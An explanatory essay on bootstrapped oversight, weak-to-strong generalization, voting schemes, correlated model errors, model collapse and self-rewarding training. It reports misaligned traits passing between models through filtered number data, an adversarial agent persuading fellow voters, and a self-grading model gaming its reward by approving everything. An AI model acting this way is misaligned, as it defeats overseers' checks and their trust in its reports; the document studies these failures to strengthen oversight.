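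EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that in principle a student could predict its labels better by modelling its supervisor's inaccuracies as well as the task. This may be easy for a future system with human supervisors, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can predict typical human mistakes well. The students in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments had no such training in how small models go wrong, so the researchers warn that their results may be too optimistic.

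To discourage copying, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It relies on the student's own answer being better than the label, and it would reinforce any errors the student was already confident in.

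Simpler remedies helped less. Adding random noise to the labels made them harder to imitate but didn't improve the final result. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Training models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels didn't improve their performance on the hardest puzzles, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

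Later theory has made the role of disagreement more precise. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number and error is the average squared distance from the truth. In the simplest case they prove that

*student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them*

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student ends up 0.06 away from the labels, the student's error is at most 0.04.

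The proof is similar to Pythagoras' theorem. Training gives the student the expressible set of answers closest to the teacher's labels. Suppose the student can express the truth, as well as any blend of two sets of answers it can express. Then the lines from the student's answers to the teacher's labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the teacher is further from the truth than the student is.

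On this account, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as its answers differ from the teacher's. If it can fit every one of the teacher's mistakes, it is not guaranteed to improve at all. The disagreement is easy to measure without knowing the right answers. But the guarantee holds only if the student can represent the right answers, and nobody can confirm this on a task that nobody can judge. A student that disagrees with its teacher because it has misunderstood the task would look much the same.

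Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that the student doesn't need long pretraining either. In their simple two-layer networks, a wide student can outperform the narrow teacher that provided all its labels. Stopping training early makes this possible, which fits what Burns and colleagues saw. The student's gain over the teacher also has provable limits.

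*Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* (2025) considers a student trained on labels that are barely better than guesses, again in a simplified mathematical model. As the problem grows, the student either learns the task or guesses like its teacher. These outcomes loosely resemble two basins of attraction, although the paper considers only one round of training.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that real language models gain more from training when their knowledge differs from their teachers'. But in bootstrapped oversight, the teacher is often made of copies of the student's predecessor, which had the same pretraining as the student and probably has the same blind spots.

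### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that when a student and teacher share an origin, the student can also pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards it did so more than 60% of the time, although the training data contained only numbers.

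The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which is known to make some models malicious in other ways. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it produced. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers, such as recommending violence, to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students of an ordinary teacher almost never did.

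The traits generally passed only between models with the same base model, the pretrained network from which teacher and student both start. Number lists from a model with a different base had little or no effect. This suggests that the lists did not contain hidden references to owls, since other models should have been able to pick those up too.

A short calculation explains why the base matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *v*. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

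*ηJᵀJv*

where η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by *v* gives η|*Jv*|², which is never negative. So the student's weights never move away from the teacher's new weights, whatever the input was about. If *Jv* isn't zero, they move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did. With a different base, the same outputs correspond to different changes in the weights, and the argument no longer works.

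Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. The proof doesn't establish how strongly a trait will pass, or whether many large steps will behave the same way. The researchers found a similar effect in a small image network, which learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating its teacher's outputs on images of pure noise, even though those outputs didn't stand for digits. A student that started from different weights didn't learn to do this.

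Later work suggests that the effect is real but easy to disrupt. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced much of it to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have continued differently. When they left those places out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it too.

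In iterated amplification, then, checking every training answer for mistakes may not keep a wrong aim out of the next model, because the answers could all be correct and still carry the aim. Distilling into a student with a different base model would block the route that Cloud and colleagues found, and the student might also be less likely to share its teacher's blind spots. But an aim that is visible in the answers could still pass to any student.

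Cloud and colleagues mostly tested a single transfer from teacher to student, so their experiments do not show whether a trait would grow over many rounds. Roe and colleagues followed traits over several generations. When each generation started from the original model, the condition under which subliminal learning should work, the traits usually held steady or faded.

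## Can voting push the error rate back down?

Voting can remove random errors earlier than distillation does, before an answer reaches the human or the training set. Three copies of a worker answer the same question, and the system keeps the answer that at least two of them give.

Suppose the question has two possible answers and each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), and all three with probability ε³. The vote fails in both cases, so its error rate is

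*3ε² − 2ε³*

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong 0.03% of the time. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. At 50%, voting has no effect on the error rate, and above 50% it makes the error rate worse. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

### Voting against splitting

Splitting a question among ten workers multiplies a small error rate by about ten. Now let a three-way vote replace each of the ten workers. The error rate after one round is then roughly 30ε², or exactly

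*1 − (1 − (3ε² − 2ε³))^10*

The error rate falls over successive rounds if it starts below a threshold of about 3.5%, and rises if it starts above it. A starting rate of 1% falls to 0.3%, 0.03% and 0.0002% over three rounds. A starting rate of 3% falls slowly at first, reaching 2.6%, 2.0%, 1.2% and 0.4% over four rounds. A starting rate of 5% rises to 7%, 13%, 39% and 98% over four rounds.

With the vote, any starting error rate below 3.5% converges to zero over repeated rounds. This threshold depends on team size and drops to about 0.3% for a hundred workers. Both thresholds depend on errors being independent and the vote itself never going wrong.

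### Christiano's version of the vote

In 2016, Christiano proposed this kind of vote for reliability amplification. His workers are general agents that may have to decide what to do, so he needed a definition of error that covers more than wrong answers.

He starts from a policy, a possibly random rule for how to act in every situation. A policy is benign, roughly, if it doesn't work against the people it serves. It is ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some benign policy is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest gap between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. One can picture drawing an agent from a bag, where the agent is aligned with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise an adversary.

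The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three agents from the bag.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes, and choose at random among those with the most approvals.

If all three agents are aligned, the chosen action is fine. If two or more are adversaries, the procedure fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². The outcome therefore depends mostly on the case with one adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. In that case, a random choice among the proposals would pick the adversary's a third of the time, so the total failure rate would be about ε, the same as with one agent. The vote helps only if the aligned agents can recognise a bad proposal more often than chance. Christiano points out that any real advantage over chance reduces the failure rate, and that repeating the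 procedure can reduce it further.

If a lone adversary's proposal wins with probability *c*, the failure rate is about 3*c*ε + 3ε². For very small ε the first term dominates, so one vote divides the error by at most 1/(3*c*). With *c* at 10%, the error falls by a factor of about three, which is too little to offset the tenfold growth from splitting. Even with *c* at 2%, the threshold in the ten-worker example falls from 3.5% to about 1.4%.

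Voting is harder to apply to a sequence of decisions, because three aligned agents may each have a sensible plan for the transit system but propose different first steps. Once the group takes one agent's first step, only that agent knows what was supposed to come next. If that agent then fails, the other two can't continue the plan. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for two agents to share a plan if the third could settle later disputes.

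### When does the loop gain more than it loses?

Voting makes a system more reliable, but it leaves each agent less time to think about the problem. Splitting makes the system more capable but less reliable. Christiano hopes to alternate them so that both capability and reliability rise, and he gives a condition for this:

*Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R*

Here Δ′ (delta prime) is the capability that a round of splitting adds, and *R′* is the factor by which the round multiplies the error rate. Δ is the capability that a round of voting removes, and *R* is the factor by which the round divides the error rate. The logarithms appear because, across rounds, the factors multiply while the changes in capability add. For example, two tenfold increases in error make a hundredfold increase, and log 100 is twice log 10.

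The left side is therefore the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. If a split multiplies error by 10 and a vote divides it by 3, offsetting the error from one split takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, votes. The loop makes progress only if a split adds more than about 2.1 times the capability that a vote removes.

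For an ideal vote, *R* is about 1/(3ε), so it grows as the error shrinks, and the condition becomes easy to meet once the error is small enough. Suppose three rounds of splitting more than make up for the capability lost in one vote. The splitting multiplies the error by about 1,000 and the vote turns ε into 3ε², so the error shrinks overall if ε is below about 1 in 3,000.

Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He expected a real vote to reduce the error rate by a constant factor rather than square it, because aligned agents won't always agree or notice a bad proposal. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure limits how far the error rate can fall.

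### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers, whose parts often failed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can be more reliable than its parts. He begins with a memory cell that has a small chance of flipping its content in every cycle. If that chance is 1%, the probability that the cell holds the right value falls to about 57% after 100 cycles and approaches 50% in the long run.

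His remedy was to build each circuit three times and feed the three outputs into a component that passes on the majority value. But this component can also fail. Let *x* be the error rate of each input and η (eta) the chance that the voting component gives the opposite of what it should. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component fails. So the new error rate is

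*x′ = η + (1 − 2η)(3x² − 2x³)*

An error rate of 50% is always a fixed point. Setting *x′* equal to *x* and dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation, whose smaller root is

*x = ½ (1 − √((1 − 6η)/(1 − 2η)))*

The root is a real number below 1/2 only if η is below 1/6. In that case, any starting error below 1/2 moves toward the root as the process repeats. If η is 1/6 or more, the error drifts to 1/2 from any starting value, and the output eventually becomes unrelated to the input.

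For small η the root is about η + 3η². The error rate can't fall below the voting component's own failure rate, because a machine's output can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it. If the voting component fails 1% of the time, error settles at 1.03%, and if it fails 8% of the time, error settles at nearly 11%.

Voting with more inputs can work with less reliable components. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the calculation to any odd number of inputs. The limit on the component error rate η rises from about 17% for three inputs to 23% for five and 30% for nine, but voting still can't bring the error rate below η.

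The 1/6 limit applies when the machine only has to preserve a value. When it computes, its components combine inputs that carry different messages, and one wrong input can make the result wrong. Von Neumann therefore assumed that a computing step can triple the error, much as splitting multiplies it by ten. With one vote after every computing step, his proof works only if η is below 0.73%, and a final error rate of 2% requires components that fail no more than 0.41% of the time. More votes per step would raise the limit on η, but never above 1/6.

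The number of components roughly triples with every extra step in the longest chain, so he called the construction impractical. However, later constructions still follow its basic pattern of alternating computing and error-correcting stages, which *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes as the hallmark of his method.

The same calculation for teams of ten workers gives a much stricter limit. If every worker's answer comes from a vote that fails with probability η, a low-error state exists only if η is below about 0.09%. When η is 0.05%, the error settles near 0.6% instead of zero, and only if it starts below a threshold just under 3%.

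This matters little when the answers are numbers, because a short program can count identical numbers almost perfectly. But if the answers are arguments about a transit plan, a person or a model has to decide which ones are equivalent, and η could easily exceed 0.09%.

Von Neumann also found a way past the floor, which he called multiplexing. A bundle of many wires carries each message, and the machine reads the message as "yes" if nearly all the wires carry "yes". Groups of three wires vote in parallel to correct errors in the bundle, so no single component decides the result. If the components are reliable enough, adding wires can make the chance of a wrong message as small as the designer likes. The designer must also shuffle the wires between stages, because wires that branch from the same output carry the same error and would vote together.

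### Where workers differ from wires

A wire carries one of two values, only one of which is right, but a question put to an agent may have many acceptable answers. Christiano's example is an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, usually no two copies will agree and the bad answer will look just like the rest, so voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

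Unlike wires, agents can also persuade one another. Among three agents, there is a chance of about 3ε that at least one is an adversary. An adversary much cleverer than the others may talk them into its own proposal, or steer the choice between their two proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see. In the worst case, a single adversary always gets its way, so voting roughly triples the failure rate. Christiano therefore assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. He doubts that any scheme could protect a group of mostly friendly humans from a malicious superintelligence among them.

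The formulas also hold only if errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model. For example, workers that are wrong 1% of the time might all fail on the same 0.2% of questions and fail independently on another 0.8%. The vote removes nearly all of the independent failures but none of the shared ones, so its error rate is 0.22% instead of the 0.03% expected if all errors were independent. Splitting a task among ten workers then raises the error rate to 2.2%, more than the 1% the loop started with.

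Adding voters barely helps. Even with a thousand copies, the 0.2% of questions on which they all fail together remains, and splitting the task turns that into a 2% error rate. With three-way votes, the error rate falls from 1% only if the copies share failures on fewer than about 0.075% of questions, or about one in thirteen of each copy's failures.

Shared failures are also worse than von Neumann's faulty voting component, because they grow with the workers' own mistakes instead of adding the same amount of error every round. Of the 2.2% in the example, about 2 percentage points come from failures that all copies had in common. If distillation reproduces these failures faithfully, the next round's voters will share failures on 2% of questions, ten times as many as before. For this part of the error, λ is therefore about ten, the same as without voting.

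The same problem affects any set of safeguards meant to back each other up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion, but if they always coincide, it is 10%. After comparing seven techniques, including iterated amplification, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the conditions that would defeat one would also defeat others.

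### How often do models err together?

One response is to have different models vote instead of copies of the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this would help by comparing models' answers in two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

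On one collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

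More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

*(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

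Their measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The measure rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

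Some of this agreement may not reflect shared mistakes. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one and be marked wrong together. This would affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real mistakes. But bad answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the agreement among weaker models, which get many questions wrong.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier comparison of a larger group, found that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied widely between questions, and on some of them all 37 models picked the same wrong answer.

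Voting corrects fewer errors when models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

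Replacing the vote with a model that judges the answers doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, and that model overrated less accurate ones because it marked shared mistakes as correct. When Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade written answers, it rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

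All of these figures come from questions with a fixed list of answers, and most compare different models, so they don't measure how often copies of one model fail together on open questions. But copies share all their training, so they probably share at least as many blind spots as models from different companies. The competition problems in Wu and colleagues' study, where a model's most common answer was wrong, are examples of these shared blind spots.

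### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

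The system MAKER gives every move to a separate call of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the new position, which the system passes to the next call. No call receives the long history of moves, which guards against self-conditioning.

For each move, MAKER keeps drawing answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

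*p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)*

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the chance of getting a million moves right is practically zero. Taking the majority of three answers raises that chance only to about 4%, because an error rate of three in a million still produces about three mistakes. Sampling answers until one leads by three votes raises it to 99.9%. This takes little more computation than a three-way majority, since on most moves the first three answers agree and voting stops.

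The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. This depends on splitting the task finely. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely give exactly the same sequence, and the number of calls needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or don't follow the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the overall error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. Without the filter, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected in the whole puzzle if errors were independent.

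With a lead of three votes and the filter, Meyerson and colleagues solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. One move took 18 votes to decide. In two of the wrong answers they print for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But the two answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as different candidates and their votes were not added together.

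In an earlier test, the model attempted 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. This is limited evidence that its errors are independent. At an error rate of one in a thousand, two independent runs would share only about 0.01 errors on average, and a test of this size would probably miss a shared failure that affects one move in 100,000. In the full puzzle, a single move on which the model gave a wrong answer more often than the right one would probably have ruined the run, and requiring a larger voting lead would have made that failure more certain.

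The puzzle suited the method. The researchers split the task and supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each move had exactly one right answer, which a program could compare word for word. The position contained everything the next call needed, and the moves were so alike that the model's error rate stayed nearly constant. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure that rate on a sample and choose *k* before starting. None of this holds for a question such as which transit design a city should build.

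Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only execution, not insight, and that some important problems may not be possible to split so finely. In a preliminary experiment, they let the model choose how to split each problem, while other calls voted on the proposed splits and on how to combine the results. The model multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit problems right.

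## What happens when a model learns only from its own judgement?

Voting in MAKER left the model unchanged. If a loop instead trains the model on answers it wrote or approved, its judgement in one round affects its judgement in the next. In the simplest loop of this kind, each model trains on whatever the previous one wrote, without any selection among the answers.

### Training on unfiltered output

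Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models trained on the output of earlier models, because text from language models was spreading across the web, where developers collect training data. They found that each successive model tends to reflect the original data less accurately, which they call model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output has much less variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

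Finite samples are enough to make models lose rare topics. Suppose one transit question in a thousand is about river tunnels, and each model trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies perfectly. The first sample still has a 37% chance of containing no tunnel questions. If it contains none, the model trained on it never produces one, and neither does any later model. With a fixed sample size, every topic but one eventually disappears this way.

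Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for bell curves. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples of the previous curve. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, yet the average squared distance from the original grows without limit. This happens because a typical run narrows and stops moving, while a few increasingly rare runs end up far enough from the original to drive up the average.

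Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then on text generated by its predecessors. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When every round of training included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such studies discard old data every round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They analysed linear regression, with each fit using noisy labels from earlier fits. If new data replace the old, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. If all the data are kept, the error is the first error multiplied by

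*1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²*

When old data is kept, the noise from round *i* affects only one part in *i* of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks by a factor of *i*². The sum of the factors 1/*i*² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. In the straight-line map, λ is 1 whether old data is replaced or kept. Replacing it keeps δ constant, so error rises steadily, while keeping it makes δ shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Enlarging the dataset is not enough if it contains only the latest model's output, because error then still grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

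As the theory predicts, error rose in small language models trained on children's stories when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. In image models trained on faces, error rose slowly even when all the data were kept, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the language models in this experiment were staying close to other models' writing when they stayed close to the original data.

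### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word to mean error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it to mean that a model does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data.

The regression example avoids collapse under the first definition but not the second. After 100 rounds of accumulating data, its error is only 1.6 times the initial error. But the same amount of real data would have cut the error to a hundredth of its initial value, so the model's error is over 160 times what it could have been. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes the general point that researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse.

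More recent theory asks when the error vanishes altogether. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, return to the bell curve and keep all old data. Each new batch mixes real samples with the model's own, and the training procedure can't tell them apart. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the following quantity, added up over all rounds, grows without limit:

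*(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)*

If batches are equal in size, the second factor shrinks like 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number. Any fixed real share, even 1%, is then enough. A real share that falls like 1/log *t* is also enough, but one that falls like 1/√*t* isn't.

However, Turgeman and Tirer show that convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic. At 90% synthetic, their equations imply that the squared error of the mean falls roughly as *t*^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data is real. With no fresh real data, this error stays within twice its initial value but doesn't vanish.

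Keeping the original data in the training set doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that collapse can still happen arbitrarily quickly if certain technical conditions fail. A fixed supply of fresh data may not be enough either if the loop discards its old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a loop in which errors kept accumulating when each round's data were 10% fresh and 90% from the current model.

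Keeping the first human judgements may hold error near its starting level in bootstrapped oversight. But the scheme is meant to do better than those judgements, which requires the loop to favour good outputs over bad ones.

### A model that grades itself

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model selects training data by grading its own answers. Each new model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

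Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why such loops improve instead of collapsing. Their theorem uses a simplified reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

*r(y) = log π(y)*

Here π(*y*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y*. An answer scores well only because the model was likely to give it, since there is no separate grading step. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and a parameter β controls how far the new model can move from the old one.

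The analysis depends on a condition number, κ (kappa), which is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that is always certain has a κ of 1, and one that always gives its top answer a probability of 50% has a κ of 2. Long answers can make κ large. A model that is 90% sure of each of 50 words gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.5%, so κ is about 194.

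The first result concerns a single round of training. A question counts as a failure if the trained model gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half. Fu and colleagues prove that in some hard cases, the failure rate of any self-rewarding algorithm is at least about

*√(κ₀ log|Π| / n)*

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number, *n* is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of models that the algorithm can choose from. If κ₀ is about as large as *n*, a single round can't be relied on.

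The second result covers *T* rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − *s* or less is at most

*(1 / (γs√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]*

The minimum confidence *c* is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives to its top answer on any question. The margin γ (gamma) is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between a top answer and the next most likely answer. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero in every round.

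Only the second term in the square brackets contains κ₀, and that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and a minimum confidence of 1%, each extra round divides the term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

The bound supports a weaker conclusion. Since *c* also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/*c*. The fading term is therefore never larger than the lasting term, even after one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model that is very unsure of some answers also makes *c* small, which increases the lasting term.

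### Consistent but wrong

The theorem doesn't mention correct answers at all. What Fu and colleagues call the optimal response is the model's own most likely answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. If β is 1 and training fits the reward perfectly, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%:

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | κ for this question |
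|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 1.04 |

By the theorem's measures, this loop is succeeding. κ falls towards 1 and the margin widens, while the right answer all but disappears.

The theorem requires a smaller β, at most about 1/√*n*. In the paper's training loss, a smaller β strengthens the effect, and with β at 0.1 the wrong answer would jump from 60% to 98.9% in one round. (The paper's general objective uses β the other way round, but the two agree when β is 1.)

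With two possible answers, this map has fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100%. The middle one is unstable, so the loop converges on consistently giving whichever answer starts ahead, whether or not it is correct.

A model that learns only from its own judgement can still become considerably more accurate. Suppose it starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly on 80 questions out of 100 and a 40% chance on the other 20. Over successive rounds, its average accuracy rises from 56% to 62%, 70% and 78%, then levels off at 80%. A vote among a very large number of copies of the starting model would also score 80%.

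On the other 20 questions, though, training has turned a random error into a systematic one. Two copies of the starting model would disagree 48% of the time, but after three rounds this would fall to 7%, so people would lose a useful sign that the model had been unsure.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit any outside preference. They say the model first becomes stable and then learns efficiently. But the later rounds use the same kind of reward, so they provide no information about an outside preference either.

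### Why the gains level off

Grading can be more informative than log-probability, because a model may recognise a good answer that it rarely gives. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on this possibility. It defines the solver's ability as the quality of a single answer from the model, and the verifier's ability as the quality of the answer the model picks from several of its own. The solver-verifier gap is the difference between the two.

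Training on the picked answers improves the solver. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves at a rate proportional to the gap, and the verifier does too, but more slowly. Let *a* and *b* be the two rates per unit of gap, with *a* greater than *b*. If the gap eventually closes, it shrinks exponentially, and the solver's total improvement is

*(a / (a − b)) × initial gap*

If the verifier doesn't improve, *b* is zero and the solver improves by exactly the initial gap. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver improves by twice the initial gap. In both cases, the gains stop once the answers the verifier picks are no better than those the solver gives on its own. In the full model, the loop can also stop before the gap closes.

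To test this, the researchers trained small models on their own selected answers for ten passes. Exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's results well in all four settings shown. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on grade-school problems. It was tested on the same questions it had trained on, but it had never been trained on their correct answers.

These fits are weaker evidence about correctness than they look. The curves track the model's uncertainty about its answers, and that uncertainty would also fall in the example where a wrong answer takes over. Sun and colleagues call their equations phenomenological, meaning they chose them to describe the observed behaviour and did not derive them from how networks learn. The accuracy figures show that these models improved, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a model will improve when its uncertainty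 falls.

They also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a larger model. This raised scores on competition mathematics by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On grade-school problems, it made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 solved 91% of the grade-school problems, while both self-trained models already solved about 89%, so its answers left little room for improvement. The timing of the outside answers (early, late or evenly throughout) changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

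### When training changes the grader

A model that grades its own work can also raise its score by becoming more lenient. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) show this with Cohere's Command R7B in *Soft-SVeRL*. They gave it prompts with several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, and had another model turn each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B wrote a response, judged it against each item, and was rewarded based on how many items it had marked as satisfied.

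The researchers measured real performance with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. After 400 training steps, the model's score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself had risen. They call this always-yes collapse because the model ends up approving almost everything.

Dash and colleagues identify two causes. First, the model has the same blind spots when it grades as when it writes, so it is likely to be overconfident about the answers that are easiest for it to write. Second, the same weights write and grade the responses, so training can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the grader more lenient, and nothing in the reward favours improving the responses.

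In another of their runs, a frozen copy of the original model did the grading, and the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, practically the same as at the start. The frozen grader had the same blind spots and judged too poorly to improve the model, but it couldn't become more lenient. The stable score suggests that most of the damage in the collapsed run came from letting training change the grader, although that run was twice as long.

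As a remedy, the model votes more than once on each checklist item to reduce random error. It also practises grading on examples with known correct verdicts and on its own recent responses, with its votes as the verdicts. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were, and the model doesn't practise on items in between. A penalty also discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item.

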